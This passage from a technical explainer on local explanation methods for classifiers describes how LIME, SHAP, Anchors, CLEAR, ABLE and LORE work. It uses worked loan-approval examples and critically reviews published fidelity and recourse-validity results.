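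- L is the weighted squared error, the sum of πx(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all the samples.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a linear formula it is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation.

Finding the best K features exactly could mean trying a vast number of combinations, so the algorithm approximates this part:

1. Divide the input into interpretable features.
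2. Pick a random number of features, keep that many at random and turn off the rest. Repeat this N times.
3. Turn each row of switches back into a real input, such as a document with words missing, and query the model.
4. Weight each sample by its distance from the original.
5. Choose K features with the lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero.
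6. Fit an ordinary weighted regression to those K features alone.

The running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to make N predictions. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

The weights can be used to predict how the model's output would change if features were removed. In an example from a blog post kept with LIME's code, a random forest gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being in the atheist class. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 toward that class. Removing both should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and LIME's developers report that it does.

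### An example with two switches

Suppose a bank's model considers only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has a guarantor. Its probability of approval is 0.9 with both, 0.7 with the job alone, 0.3 with the guarantor alone and 0.1 with neither. The formula

0.1 + 0.6 × job + 0.2 × guarantor

fits all four outputs exactly. The job is worth 0.6 whether or not she has a guarantor, so a single number can describe its effect.

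A second bank wants applicants to have both a job and a guarantor. Its model outputs 0.9 for an applicant with both, 0.2 with only one and 0.1 with neither. If the four samples have equal weights, each coefficient in the fitted linear model is the average output with the feature minus the average without it. The job's coefficient is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and the guarantor's is also 0.4. The constant is −0.05.

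| Applicant has | First bank | Linear fit | Second bank | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and guarantor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Job only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Guarantor only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The second fit is wrong in every row, including the applicant's own, and its last entry is not a possible probability. Losing her job would lower her probability by 0.7, or by only 0.1 if she had no guarantor. The coefficient of 0.4 is the average of these two effects, so it is wrong in both cases. No choice of coefficients can fix this, because a linear formula has no term for the two features acting together.

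Giving less weight to distant samples improves the fit at the input. If each switched-off feature halves a sample's weight, both coefficients rise to 0.5 and the formula predicts 0.83 for the applicant. As the weight of the altered samples shrinks toward zero, the coefficients approach 0.7, the true effect of losing one feature, but the formula then predicts −0.5 for an applicant with neither feature. So the job's coefficient can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7 for the same model and applicant, depending on the kernel width.

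Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing the result to the user. The LIME package returns R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula accounts for. For the second bank with equal weights, R² is 0.78, which most users would consider a decent fit even though the formula misses the interaction completely.

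The choice of which features to switch on and off can also hide what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off can't show that the model relies on the overall color, however many samples LIME takes.

### Tables

Numerical features such as income don't have an obvious "off" position. The LIME package creates one by dividing each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. A feature's switch is on if the sample's value falls in the same bin as the explained input's value. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation might then give a weight to "income between £24,000 and £33,000" rather than to income itself.

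Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the sampling in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each feature, LIME picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value within it from a truncated bell curve, using the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. Because LIME draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features, so the samples can easily include a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in her job.

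The sign of a bin's weight is easy to misread. Suppose income is the only feature, and the average probability of approval in the four bins, from lowest income to highest, is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The weight is the average for the applicant's bin minus the average for the other three, so it is 0.4 − 0.533 = −0.133 for an applicant in the second bin and +0.133 for one in the third. The negative weight means that the applicant's bin is worse than the average of the others, not that income lowers the score, since more income helps everyone under this model. The weight also doesn't show whether a higher or lower income would help, because a model that favored middle incomes could give the same negative weight to an applicant who earned too much.

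The default neighborhood is also much wider than readers might expect from the word "local". The distance between a sample and the input depends only on how many of their bins differ, and the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A sample that shares no bins with the input therefore has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features. With ten features, a typical sample shares two or three bins with the input, and the chance of sharing all ten is about one in a million. The default 5,000 samples will therefore almost never include one with the applicant's combination of bins.

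These defaults make the second bank's problem worse. Suppose its two features were numerical, and the four outputs in the table above were the averages for samples that match the applicant's bins in both features, one or neither. For each feature, a randomly chosen bin differs from hers three times out of four, so most samples come from the part of the table where neither feature has much effect. Both coefficients fall to about 0.31, and the formula predicts 0.64 for the applicant, compared with the model's 0.9.

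Narrowing the kernel doesn't solve this. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Explaining the Explainer*, if the kernel is very narrow, only samples in the input's own bins have any weight. All their switches are on, so the regression has nothing to compare and returns a constant. If the kernel is very wide, LIME fits one linear formula to the whole model, which it was meant to avoid.

Users can turn off the bins and keep the features continuous. According to the LIME documentation, the samples then come from a bell curve centered on the average of the training data, unless the user sets another option to center it on the input. The developers say they still want better alternatives to bins and better ways to sample around a data point. Other researchers have since proposed variants with steadier sampling.

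### Images

For images, the switches are superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to explain Inception's top three labels for a picture of a dog with a guitar: electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, so the top label was wrong. The superpixels that counted toward "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked understandable. A user might reasonably trust this model more than one that made the same mistake because of the background.

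*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default version of LIME. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels, often somewhat fewer than a hundred. LIME generates 1,000 samples of the image. In each sample, every superpixel independently has a 50% chance of being replaced by its own average color. LIME then fits the linear formula and usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

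The coin flips differ from the sampling in the 2016 paper, which picks the *number* of features to keep at random, so some samples are nearly intact. With coin flips and 72 superpixels, the number in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's examples, almost every sample has between 23 and 49 superpixels switched off. The kernel can't make up for the lack of samples close to the original image, because it only weights the samples that exist. In practice, the default explanation describes how the model responds to images with about half their superpixels blurred out.

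Another problem is that replacing a patch with its average color barely changes the image if the patch is already nearly uniform, like clear blue sky. Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a patch can get a weight near zero even if it is important for the prediction. Users can choose a fixed replacement color instead, but then the weights depend on that color.

### Defaults in the paper and the package

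Many people who say they used LIME ran the package with its default settings, which differ from the published algorithm in several ways.

| | 2016 paper | Package, tables | Package, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 15,000 in the simulated tests | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How samples vary | Random number of features kept | Random bin for each feature | Coin flip for each superpixel |
| Distance | Cosine for text, L2 for images | L2 between rows of switches | Cosine between rows of switches |
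| Kernel width | Tuned by cross-validation in the simulated tests | 0.75 × √(number of features) | 0.25 |
| Choice of features | Lasso, up to K | Largest weights, up to 10 | No limit in practice |
| Final regression | Least squares | Ridge | Ridge |

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Ridge regression adds a small penalty on squared weights, which makes little difference with thousands of samples and an ordinary kernel width. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most at each step.

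The package's code, which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* reproduces, also takes the square root of the paper's exponential kernel. This makes the kernel about 1.4 times as wide.

Other implementations of LIME make different choices. Captum, a library of explanation methods, uses only 50 samples by default. One R package chooses new bins for each explained input, and another doesn't use bins. Two people can therefore report different weights as "the LIME explanation" of the same prediction without either having made a mistake. Anyone publishing a result needs to name the software and settings as well as the method.

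### From single predictions to a whole model

One explanation can't show whether a model is sound in general, so Ribeiro and colleagues added submodular pick (SP-LIME), which chooses a small set of explanations for a person to read. It first explains many inputs and scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across those explanations. It then picks explanations one at a time, each time taking the one whose features not yet shown to the reader have the highest total importance.

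This avoids showing someone five documents that all illustrate the same two words. Finding the best set exactly is intractable for large collections, but the one-at-a-time method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the importance that the best set would cover.

### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with volunteers and with simulated users, which are simple rules that stand in for a person. For the simulated tests, they used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labeled positive or negative. They trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews from each set and explained predictions on the other 400, with up to ten features per explanation.

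The paper that introduced LIME compares it with three other methods. "Parzen" approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and reports the features with the largest gradients at the input. "Greedy" removes the features that contribute most to the predicted class until the prediction changes, which makes it a crude search for a counterfactual. The third picks features at random.

The first test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use no more than ten features for any review, so the important features were known. LIME found more than 90% of them on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

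This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features, but the test was fairly easy. The explanations could include every important feature, and the score didn't penalize unimportant features or wrong weights. Logistic regression is also close to an ideal case for LIME, since its log-odds are linear in the words.

The second test was about whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly declared 25% of the features untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user who saw a LIME or Parzen explanation removed the untrustworthy features from the linear formula and checked whether the formula's prediction changed. The table gives the F1 for identifying trustworthy predictions, as a percentage averaged over 100 runs.

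| | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbors | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books: random | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Books: greedy | 53.7 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| Books: Parzen | 84.0 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| Books: LIME | 96.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| DVDs: random | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| DVDs: greedy | 52.4 | 58.1 | 46.6 | 55.1 |
| DVDs: Parzen | 87.0 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 87.3 |
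| DVDs: LIME | 96.6 | 91.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |

LIME came first in every column, but its lead over greedy and random is weak evidence that its explanations are better. Those methods don't provide weights, so their simulated users followed a harsher rule and distrusted a prediction if *any* untrustworthy feature appeared in the explanation. A quarter of the features were untrustworthy, and ten randomly chosen features would include none of them only about 6% of the time, so the user of random explanations distrusted almost every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fair, and LIME's lead over it ranged from about 2 points for random forests to more than 12 for logistic regression on the book reviews.

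The test's design also suits linear formulas. The test involves predicting what would happen if a particular group of features were removed, and a formula with weights gives a prediction for any group.

In the last test, a simulated user had to choose between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, these features were twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data they were equally common in both. They then looked for pairs of forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy couldn't identify the better forest. The user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features.

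Over 800 runs, LIME led the simulated user to the better forest more often than greedy did, and SP-LIME did best, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. Parzen was barely better than chance. Unlike real users, the simulated user recognized every artificial feature on sight. The test therefore shows that LIME's explanations contained the evidence, but a person might still overlook it.

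### SHAP and Anchors

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also gives each feature a weight. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when features are switched on one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With many features there are too many orders to try, so a version called Kernel SHAP estimates the values by weighted regression. Xplique, a software library, describes this version as LIME with a particular choice of sampling, kernel and surrogate. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, Kernel SHAP differs from LIME for tables mainly in using weights that recover the Shapley values and in not dividing features into bins.

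SHAP's weights, unlike LIME's, are guaranteed to add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. At the second bank, the job adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes after the guarantor, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4, and the guarantor's is the same. Added to the baseline of 0.1, the two values give 0.9, the model's actual output. LIME with equal weights has the same coefficients but a constant of −0.05, so it reaches only 0.75. In exchange, SHAP is less accurate for an applicant with only a job. Its values would predict 0.5 and LIME would predict 0.35, while the true output is 0.2.

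With more features, the weights themselves differ. If an image detector outputs 1 only when five particular superpixels are all present, and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives each of the five a weight of 1/5. LIME gives each about 1/16, following a formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive, so its weights add up to less than a third of the output. A user who saw these small weights might conclude that none of the five superpixels mattered much, even though removing any one would change the output from 1 to 0.

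Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the weights with an if-then rule. The rule lists a few features that, if left unchanged, almost always keep the prediction the same when the others vary. Suppose both banks approve applicants whose probability is above 0.5. At the first bank, the rule would be "if she has a steady job, approve", because the guarantor can't change the result. At the second, it would be "if she has a steady job and a guarantor, approve", which captures the interaction that the linear formula misses.

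With Anchors, the user also knows when the explanation applies. LIME leaves this vague because its neighborhood fades out gradually. But a rule doesn't show how much each feature contributes, or how close the applicant is to being refused. At the first bank, the rule is the same for an applicant with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.7. For an input near a complicated boundary, the rule may also need so many conditions that it applies to hardly any other inputs.

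## Methods that combine boundary points with linear surrogates

LIME, SHAP and Anchors vary the features of the input being explained without searching for the decision boundary. If the boundary is far away, few or none of their samples may cross it, and the explanation can be badly wrong about what would change the decision. A nearest boundary point gives one input at which the decision changes, but no general relation between the features and the output.

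Some researchers conclude that a good explanation needs both a boundary point and a linear surrogate. They find the boundary point first and use it to decide where to fit the surrogate.

### The argument from Woodward

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, take their argument from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward says that an explanation of why a quantity Y has the value y needs two parts:

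- a generalization that relates changes in some other quantity X to changes in Y
- a statement that X has the value x.

The generalization must be at least approximately true. It must give y when X is x and correctly give a different result for at least one other value that someone could set X to. A person who has it can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

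The condition about *setting* X excludes generalizations that are true but irrelevant. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, repeat a standard example. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. The reasoning is valid, but the pills don't explain why he avoids pregnancy, because he would also avoid it without them.

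Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from Mr. Jones, who earns $32,000, but would approve it if he earned $35,000. This counterfactual is true, but it is compatible with very different models. In one model, his salary might have no effect until it reaches $35,000, while in another, $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled in an MBA. If the model gave him a 0.75 probability of default, the counterfactual also doesn't show how much each feature contributed to that number. An equation with interaction terms could provide this information.

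White and d'Avila Garcez also object to the philosophy behind Wachter and colleagues' method. Wachter and colleagues borrow a condition from a theory of *knowledge* but don't argue that it also works as a theory of explanation.

The argument is convincing if the aim is to understand the model. It is weaker for Wachter and colleagues' other aims, since Mr. Jones can contest the decision or ask for a raise without an equation. A fitted equation may also be false, in which case it fails Woodward's test too, whereas anyone can confirm a boundary point by querying the model. White and d'Avila Garcez checked the random forest example in LIME's tutorial, which classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of the explanations, the linear formula's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. They therefore want every explanation to include a measurement of its error.

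### Centering the surrogate on the boundary

The simplest combined method changes where LIME samples. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that LIME's wide sampling favors features that matter across the whole dataset and hides features that matter only near the input. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents and used LIME to explain its predictions for three points in different places. LIME's three fitted lines had similar slopes, even though the nearest parts of the real boundary ran in different directions.

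Their alternative, Local Surrogate, has three steps:

1. Use the sampling stage of Growing Spheres to find the closest input that the model puts in a different class.
2. Sample points uniformly in a ball around that input.
3. Query the model for their classes and fit a linear model to the answers.

The center of the ball is just past the boundary, so the samples normally include both classes.

For the curved loan model from earlier, f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1, a surrogate fitted to the scores around the applicant's nearest boundary point has the right slope where the decision changes, unlike one fitted around the applicant herself. But the boundary surrogate gives her a score of −0.63 when her true score is −0.48, because no single linear formula is right in both places.

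Laugel and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a surrogate scores a random point from the positive class higher than one from the negative class. They calculated it in a small ball around the explained input, so the test didn't simply reuse the region Local Surrogate samples from. The middle column is LIME with a narrower kernel, which they tuned for each dataset.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
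|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel was almost enough for the crescents, which have only two features, but it helped little on the real datasets and made the results slightly worse on one. We'd expect this, since with many features hardly any of LIME's samples are close to the input, however they are weighted.

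These results have two limits. AUC needs points from both classes, so it can't be calculated for an input whose test ball doesn't reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small to reach it. The method also shares the weakness that Growing Spheres has when there are many features, so the surrogate may accurately describe a part of the boundary that isn't the closest one.

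### CLEAR

White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression), begins by finding "b-counterfactuals" (boundary counterfactuals), the smallest changes to a single feature that flip the classification. Because each one changes only one feature, they usually aren't the nearest boundary points.

CLEAR works as follows:

1. For each feature, move its value away from the original in regular steps, with the other features fixed, until the model's classification changes.
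2. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs and query the model on all of them.
3. Select a *balanced neighborhood* of about 200 of these inputs. A third come from one side of the boundary, a third from close to it and a third from the other side. In each group, take the ones nearest to the explained input.
4. Fit a regression equation that passes exactly through the explained input. The equation can be linear or logistic, and it can include squared terms and products of two features.
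5. For each feature, solve the equation for the value that would put the input on the boundary.
6. Compare this estimate with the true value from step 1. The difference is the *counterfactual fidelity error*.
7. Change the settings, such as the number of terms, and repeat until the balance between accuracy and readability is acceptable.

An optional step adds the b-counterfactuals from step 1 to the regression data and gives each one ten times the weight of an ordinary sample.

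White and d'Avila Garcez defend using a balanced neighborhood even when the boundary is far from the input and the explanation may no longer seem local. They argue that an explanation has to cover the alternative outcome as well as the actual one, so the relevant region extends from the input to just past the boundary. In their tests, replacing the balanced neighborhood with the samples nearest to the input made the estimates less accurate.

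One of their examples is a neural network that gave a woman in the Pima dataset a 0.69 probability of diabetes. CLEAR fitted the equation

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = −0.8 + 1.73 × glucose + 0.25 × blood pressure − 0.31 × glucose².

The equation first appears in the paper with +0.31 and without the minus sign in the exponent, but these must be misprints. The woman's glucose is 0.537 on a rescaled axis, and her blood pressure term and the constant add up to −0.04. So s is −0.04 + 0.929 − 0.089 = 0.80, which gives a probability of 0.69. With +0.31, it would be 0.73.

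On the boundary the probability is 0.5, so s must be 0. With blood pressure fixed, this means

−0.31 × glucose² + 1.73 × glucose − 0.04 = 0.

The solution closer to the woman's current value is 0.025, so the equation implies that her glucose would have to change by 0.025 − 0.537 = −0.512. The direct search in step 1 found a true change of −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045.

Some estimates are less accurate. For another person in the same dataset, with a probability of 0.72, the search found the glucose boundary at −1.08, but CLEAR's equation estimated it at −0.72, an error of 0.37. The errors for body mass index and age were 0.17 and 0.18. CLEAR reports these errors along with the equation, so a reader would know not to rely on the equation for glucose.

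White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR on five datasets, using 100 inputs from each and repeating the test 20 times. The table gives the percentage of estimates with an error below 0.25.

| | Adult income | Iris | Pima diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| CLEAR | 80 | 80 | 57 | 39 | 54 |
| CLEAR, with b-counterfactuals in the fit | 80 | 99.8 | 77 | 55 | 81 |

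The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score is computed on the same points that the optional step adds to the regression. On the Pima data, the step added about three points per explanation, which together had about 13% of the total weight. The equation therefore fits those points better, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate anywhere else. Step 1 already gives the user the exact answer for each single feature. An equation is mainly useful for changes that the search didn't cover, such as changing glucose and weight together, and the score doesn't measure accuracy on those.

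The second row is a fairer comparison with LIME, since those points weren't used in the fit. White and d'Avila Garcez also gave LIME better settings than its defaults, with 15,000 samples, no bins and a choice of several kernel widths. LIME wasn't designed to locate boundaries, but they argue that any satisfactory explanation should be able to locate them.

Part of CLEAR's lead over LIME comes from its more complicated equations, which had up to 14 terms, including squares and products, while LIME's used only single features. With eight terms, CLEAR's score on the Adult data fell from 80% to 35%, close to LIME's 26%. CLEAR still did much better than LIME when White and d'Avila Garcez removed the squares and products, so the choice of neighborhood and the constraint in step 4 also matter.

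The credit data show why that constraint is useful. LIME's formulas had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and classified more than 94% of the test inputs correctly, but at the explained input they were wrong by an average of 8 percentage points. Suppose the model's probability is 0.40, the formula gives 0.48, and the boundary is at 0.50. The probability has to rise by 0.10, but the formula implies a rise of only 0.02, so even with perfect coefficients, the change calculated from it would be a fifth of what is needed.

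CLEAR's equations can also fit the neighborhood well but estimate the boundary inaccurately. In one experiment on the Adult dataset without the constraint, they had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of the points correctly, but only 59% of their boundary estimates were within 0.25.

CLEAR's equations can be hard to read. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most, and they let the user simplify the equation and see how much accuracy is lost. The method was also slow, taking between 40 and 80 minutes to explain 100 predictions on a desktop computer.

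### ABLE

CLEAR keeps some samples far from the boundary, but ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) fits the surrogate only to points right beside it. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), whose paper will appear at the 2026 KDD conference on data mining, point out that if an input is far from the boundary, all the samples around it belong to one class, so countless lines classify them correctly. Most of those lines are unrelated to the real boundary.

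ABLE has three steps:

1. Create 150 points near the input by adding small random changes, none longer than 0.2 in total when each feature has a standard deviation of 1.
2. From each of these points, run an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for a small change that alters the classification. Then run a second attack from the result to return to the original class. The two resulting points form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary.
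3. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 pairs and use its coefficients as the explanation.

When there are more than two classes, the second attack has to target the original class, because it might otherwise end in a third one.

Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on six datasets. They trained three types of neural network on each dataset, which gave 18 models, and explained 100 predictions per model. They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's. To measure stability, they changed the input slightly and compared the five most important features before and after using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

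| | Mean R² | Mean Jaccard index | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, multi-step gradient attack (PGD) | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| ABLE, DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| ABLE, one-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ABLE, attack without gradients (HopSkipJump) | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

No version has both the highest fidelity and the highest stability. Only the HopSkipJump version treats the model as a black box, since the other three need its gradients. It is the least accurate of the four, but its mean R² is far above LIME's. The stability advantage is small, and GLIME, a variant of LIME with steadier sampling, scored 0.903.

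Khadka and colleagues report that ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 models, counting whichever version of ABLE did best on each model. The PGD version alone beat every competing method on 15. The three exceptions were all TabNet models, which are neural networks for tabular data that select features in several steps. On the Adult data with TabNet, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874. Khadka and colleagues suggest that small boundary-crossing changes may be harder to find for such models.

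The fidelity comparison has a serious flaw because each method was scored on points from its own neighborhood. ABLE's test points were within 0.2 of the input. LIME's default samples are spread across the whole dataset, and with the 30 features of the breast cancer data, a typical one would be more than 25 times as far from the input. A linear surrogate is usually much more accurate in a small region than in a large one, so LIME's R² of 0.026 on one of the forest-cover models, against 0.972 for ABLE, may reflect the differing test regions more than the quality of the explanations. Widening ABLE's radius to 1.0 reduced its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, which is reassuring, but that region is still much smaller than LIME's.

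It is also unclear how well the scores reflect ABLE's main purpose. The logistic regression learns only which side of the boundary each point is on, not the model's probabilities. Pairs very close to the boundary can determine its position and direction, but they give little information about how quickly the probability changes farther away. Khadka and colleagues tested the probabilities around the input and didn't directly measure how closely the surrogate's boundary matched the model's.

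They also say that the FGSM version needs only 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME. But 300 is the number of points in the final regression, and it appears to leave out the queries used to find them. The model must also classify the 150 starting points, which brings the minimum to 450 evaluations. The attacks also need gradients at 300 of those points, and every failed attack adds more. The FGSM version probably still needs fewer queries than LIME, though the running times are similar.

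### LORE

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduces LORE, which covers both sides of the boundary with a small decision tree instead of a linear surrogate. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising candidates, generates one group of neighbors in the input's class and another outside it. LORE trains the tree on both groups together. The path from the top of the tree to the input's leaf becomes a rule that explains the decision, and nearby paths that end in a different class become *counterfactual rules*.

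The bank from the previous section wants applicants to have both a job and a guarantor. For an applicant with only a job, a good tree would give the rule "if she has a job and no guarantor, refuse" and the counterfactual rule "if she has a job and a guarantor, approve". *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) argues that such rules are easier to follow than LIME's weights.

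However, LORE takes its counterfactual rules from the tree rather than from the black box. If the tree's predictions differ from the black box's, an applicant could follow the rule and still be refused.

### Recourse computed from a surrogate

The same risk applies to a common way of computing *recourse*, which is a change that a person could make to get a better decision. Many recourse methods only work on linear models, where it is relatively easy to require whole numbers, keep some features fixed or allow for future changes to the model. To use these methods on a neural network, researchers often fit a LIME surrogate and then compute recourse for the surrogate. This reverses the order of CLEAR and ABLE, because the surrogate determines where the boundary is assumed to be.

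Two curved loan models show what can go wrong. The first is f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1 again. The second is

f(x) = 0.8x1 + 2x2 − 2x2² − 1.2.

Both models give the applicant at (0.5, 0.2) a score of −0.48 and have the gradient (0.8, 1.2) there. A surrogate fitted closely around her is therefore the same for both models, and it puts her nearest boundary point at (0.685, 0.477). In the first model, that point is past the boundary, so she is approved if she moves there. In the second model, the benefit of raising x2 shrinks as x2 grows, so the same point scores −0.15 and she is refused again.

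Recourses computed from a linear surrogate often fail in experiments. *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) applied AR, an established recourse method, to three datasets on German credit, US small business loans and student grades. When the model was a logistic regression, which is linear, every recourse was valid. When it was a neural network and AR had to use a LIME surrogate, only 65% to 72% were valid. Wachter and colleagues' method, which searches the network directly, produced valid recourses every time.

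In *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Bui, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a better surrogate solves the problem. They compared several surrogates on the same three sources of data, including Laugel and colleagues' boundary-centered surrogate and their own. For their own, they draw lines from the input to the ten nearest examples with the desired outcome and find where each line crosses the model's boundary. They then sample around the nearest crossing, fit a linear boundary between the two classes and shift it toward the desired class for safety. ROAR, which appears in two rows of the table, is a recourse method that adds a margin in case the model changes. The table gives the share of valid recourses, with the average L1 size of the change in brackets.

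| | German credit | Small business | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search (Wachter and colleagues) | 100% (0.44) | 97% (1.15) | 95% (2.30) |
| LIME, nearest point on its boundary | 35% (0.45) | 97% (0.81) | 78% (1.07) |
| LIME with ROAR | 66% (1.09) | 100% (1.83) | 95% (2.41) |
| Boundary-centered surrogate with ROAR | 88% (1.29) | 100% (1.63) | 95% (2.47) |
| Bui and colleagues' surrogate | 94% (1.04) | 100% (1.72) | 95% (2.34) |

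On the German data, LIME's recourses were about as large as those from direct search, but only 35% of them worked. This suggests that they mostly went in the wrong direction rather than stopping slightly too early. The two ROAR rows give the clearest evidence for finding the boundary first, because they differ only in the surrogate. Moving the surrogate to the boundary raised validity on the German data from 66% to 88%, but required somewhat larger changes. It made no difference to validity on the other two datasets, where LIME was already good enough.

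LIME also does poorly on the German data in other studies. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) measured LIME's average fidelity to neural networks as 0.93 on artificial data, 0.54 on small business loans and 0.02 on German credit. In *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*, Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) used LIME to compute sets of five counterfactuals and counted a set as valid only if all five received the desired prediction. On the German data, between 4% and 56% of the sets were valid, depending on the settings, compared with 99% for DiCE. Bui and colleagues attribute the failures to LIME's poor match with the network.

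Methods that leave a margin for future changes also have this problem. *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (2022) points out that recourse which is robust for the linear approximation may not be robust for the original model. Querying the original model at least shows whether the recourse fails immediately. If it does, one can continue in the same direction until the decision changes, or search the model directly.

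### From counterfactuals to feature weights

Counterfactuals can also replace the linear model as a source of feature weights, or test the weights it produces. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, by Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, does both. It measures how *necessary* a feature is by letting only that feature change and counting how often a search finds a valid counterfactual. It measures how *sufficient* the feature is by fixing it, letting all the others change, and seeing how much harder it becomes to find a valid counterfactual.

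The two approaches can rank features differently. Suppose a model approves anyone for whom 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, and an applicant has the value 1 for both features. LIME and SHAP give x1 far more importance, because its coefficient is 4.5 times as large as x2's. But the applicant's score is 0.55, only just above the threshold, so changing either feature alone can reverse the decision. Lowering x1 by 0.12 is enough, and so is lowering x2 by 0.51.

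They applied these tests to the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, using 200 inputs from each of three datasets. On the German credit data, which have 20 features, changing any one of the top three produced a valid counterfactual less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced one. Holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference on the German or Adult data, so none of these features was close to sufficient.

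The rankings still have some value, since higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The comparison on the German data is also between one feature and seventeen, which gives the larger group an obvious advantage. But the results show that an applicant who changes the feature at the top of LIME's list won't necessarily change the decision.

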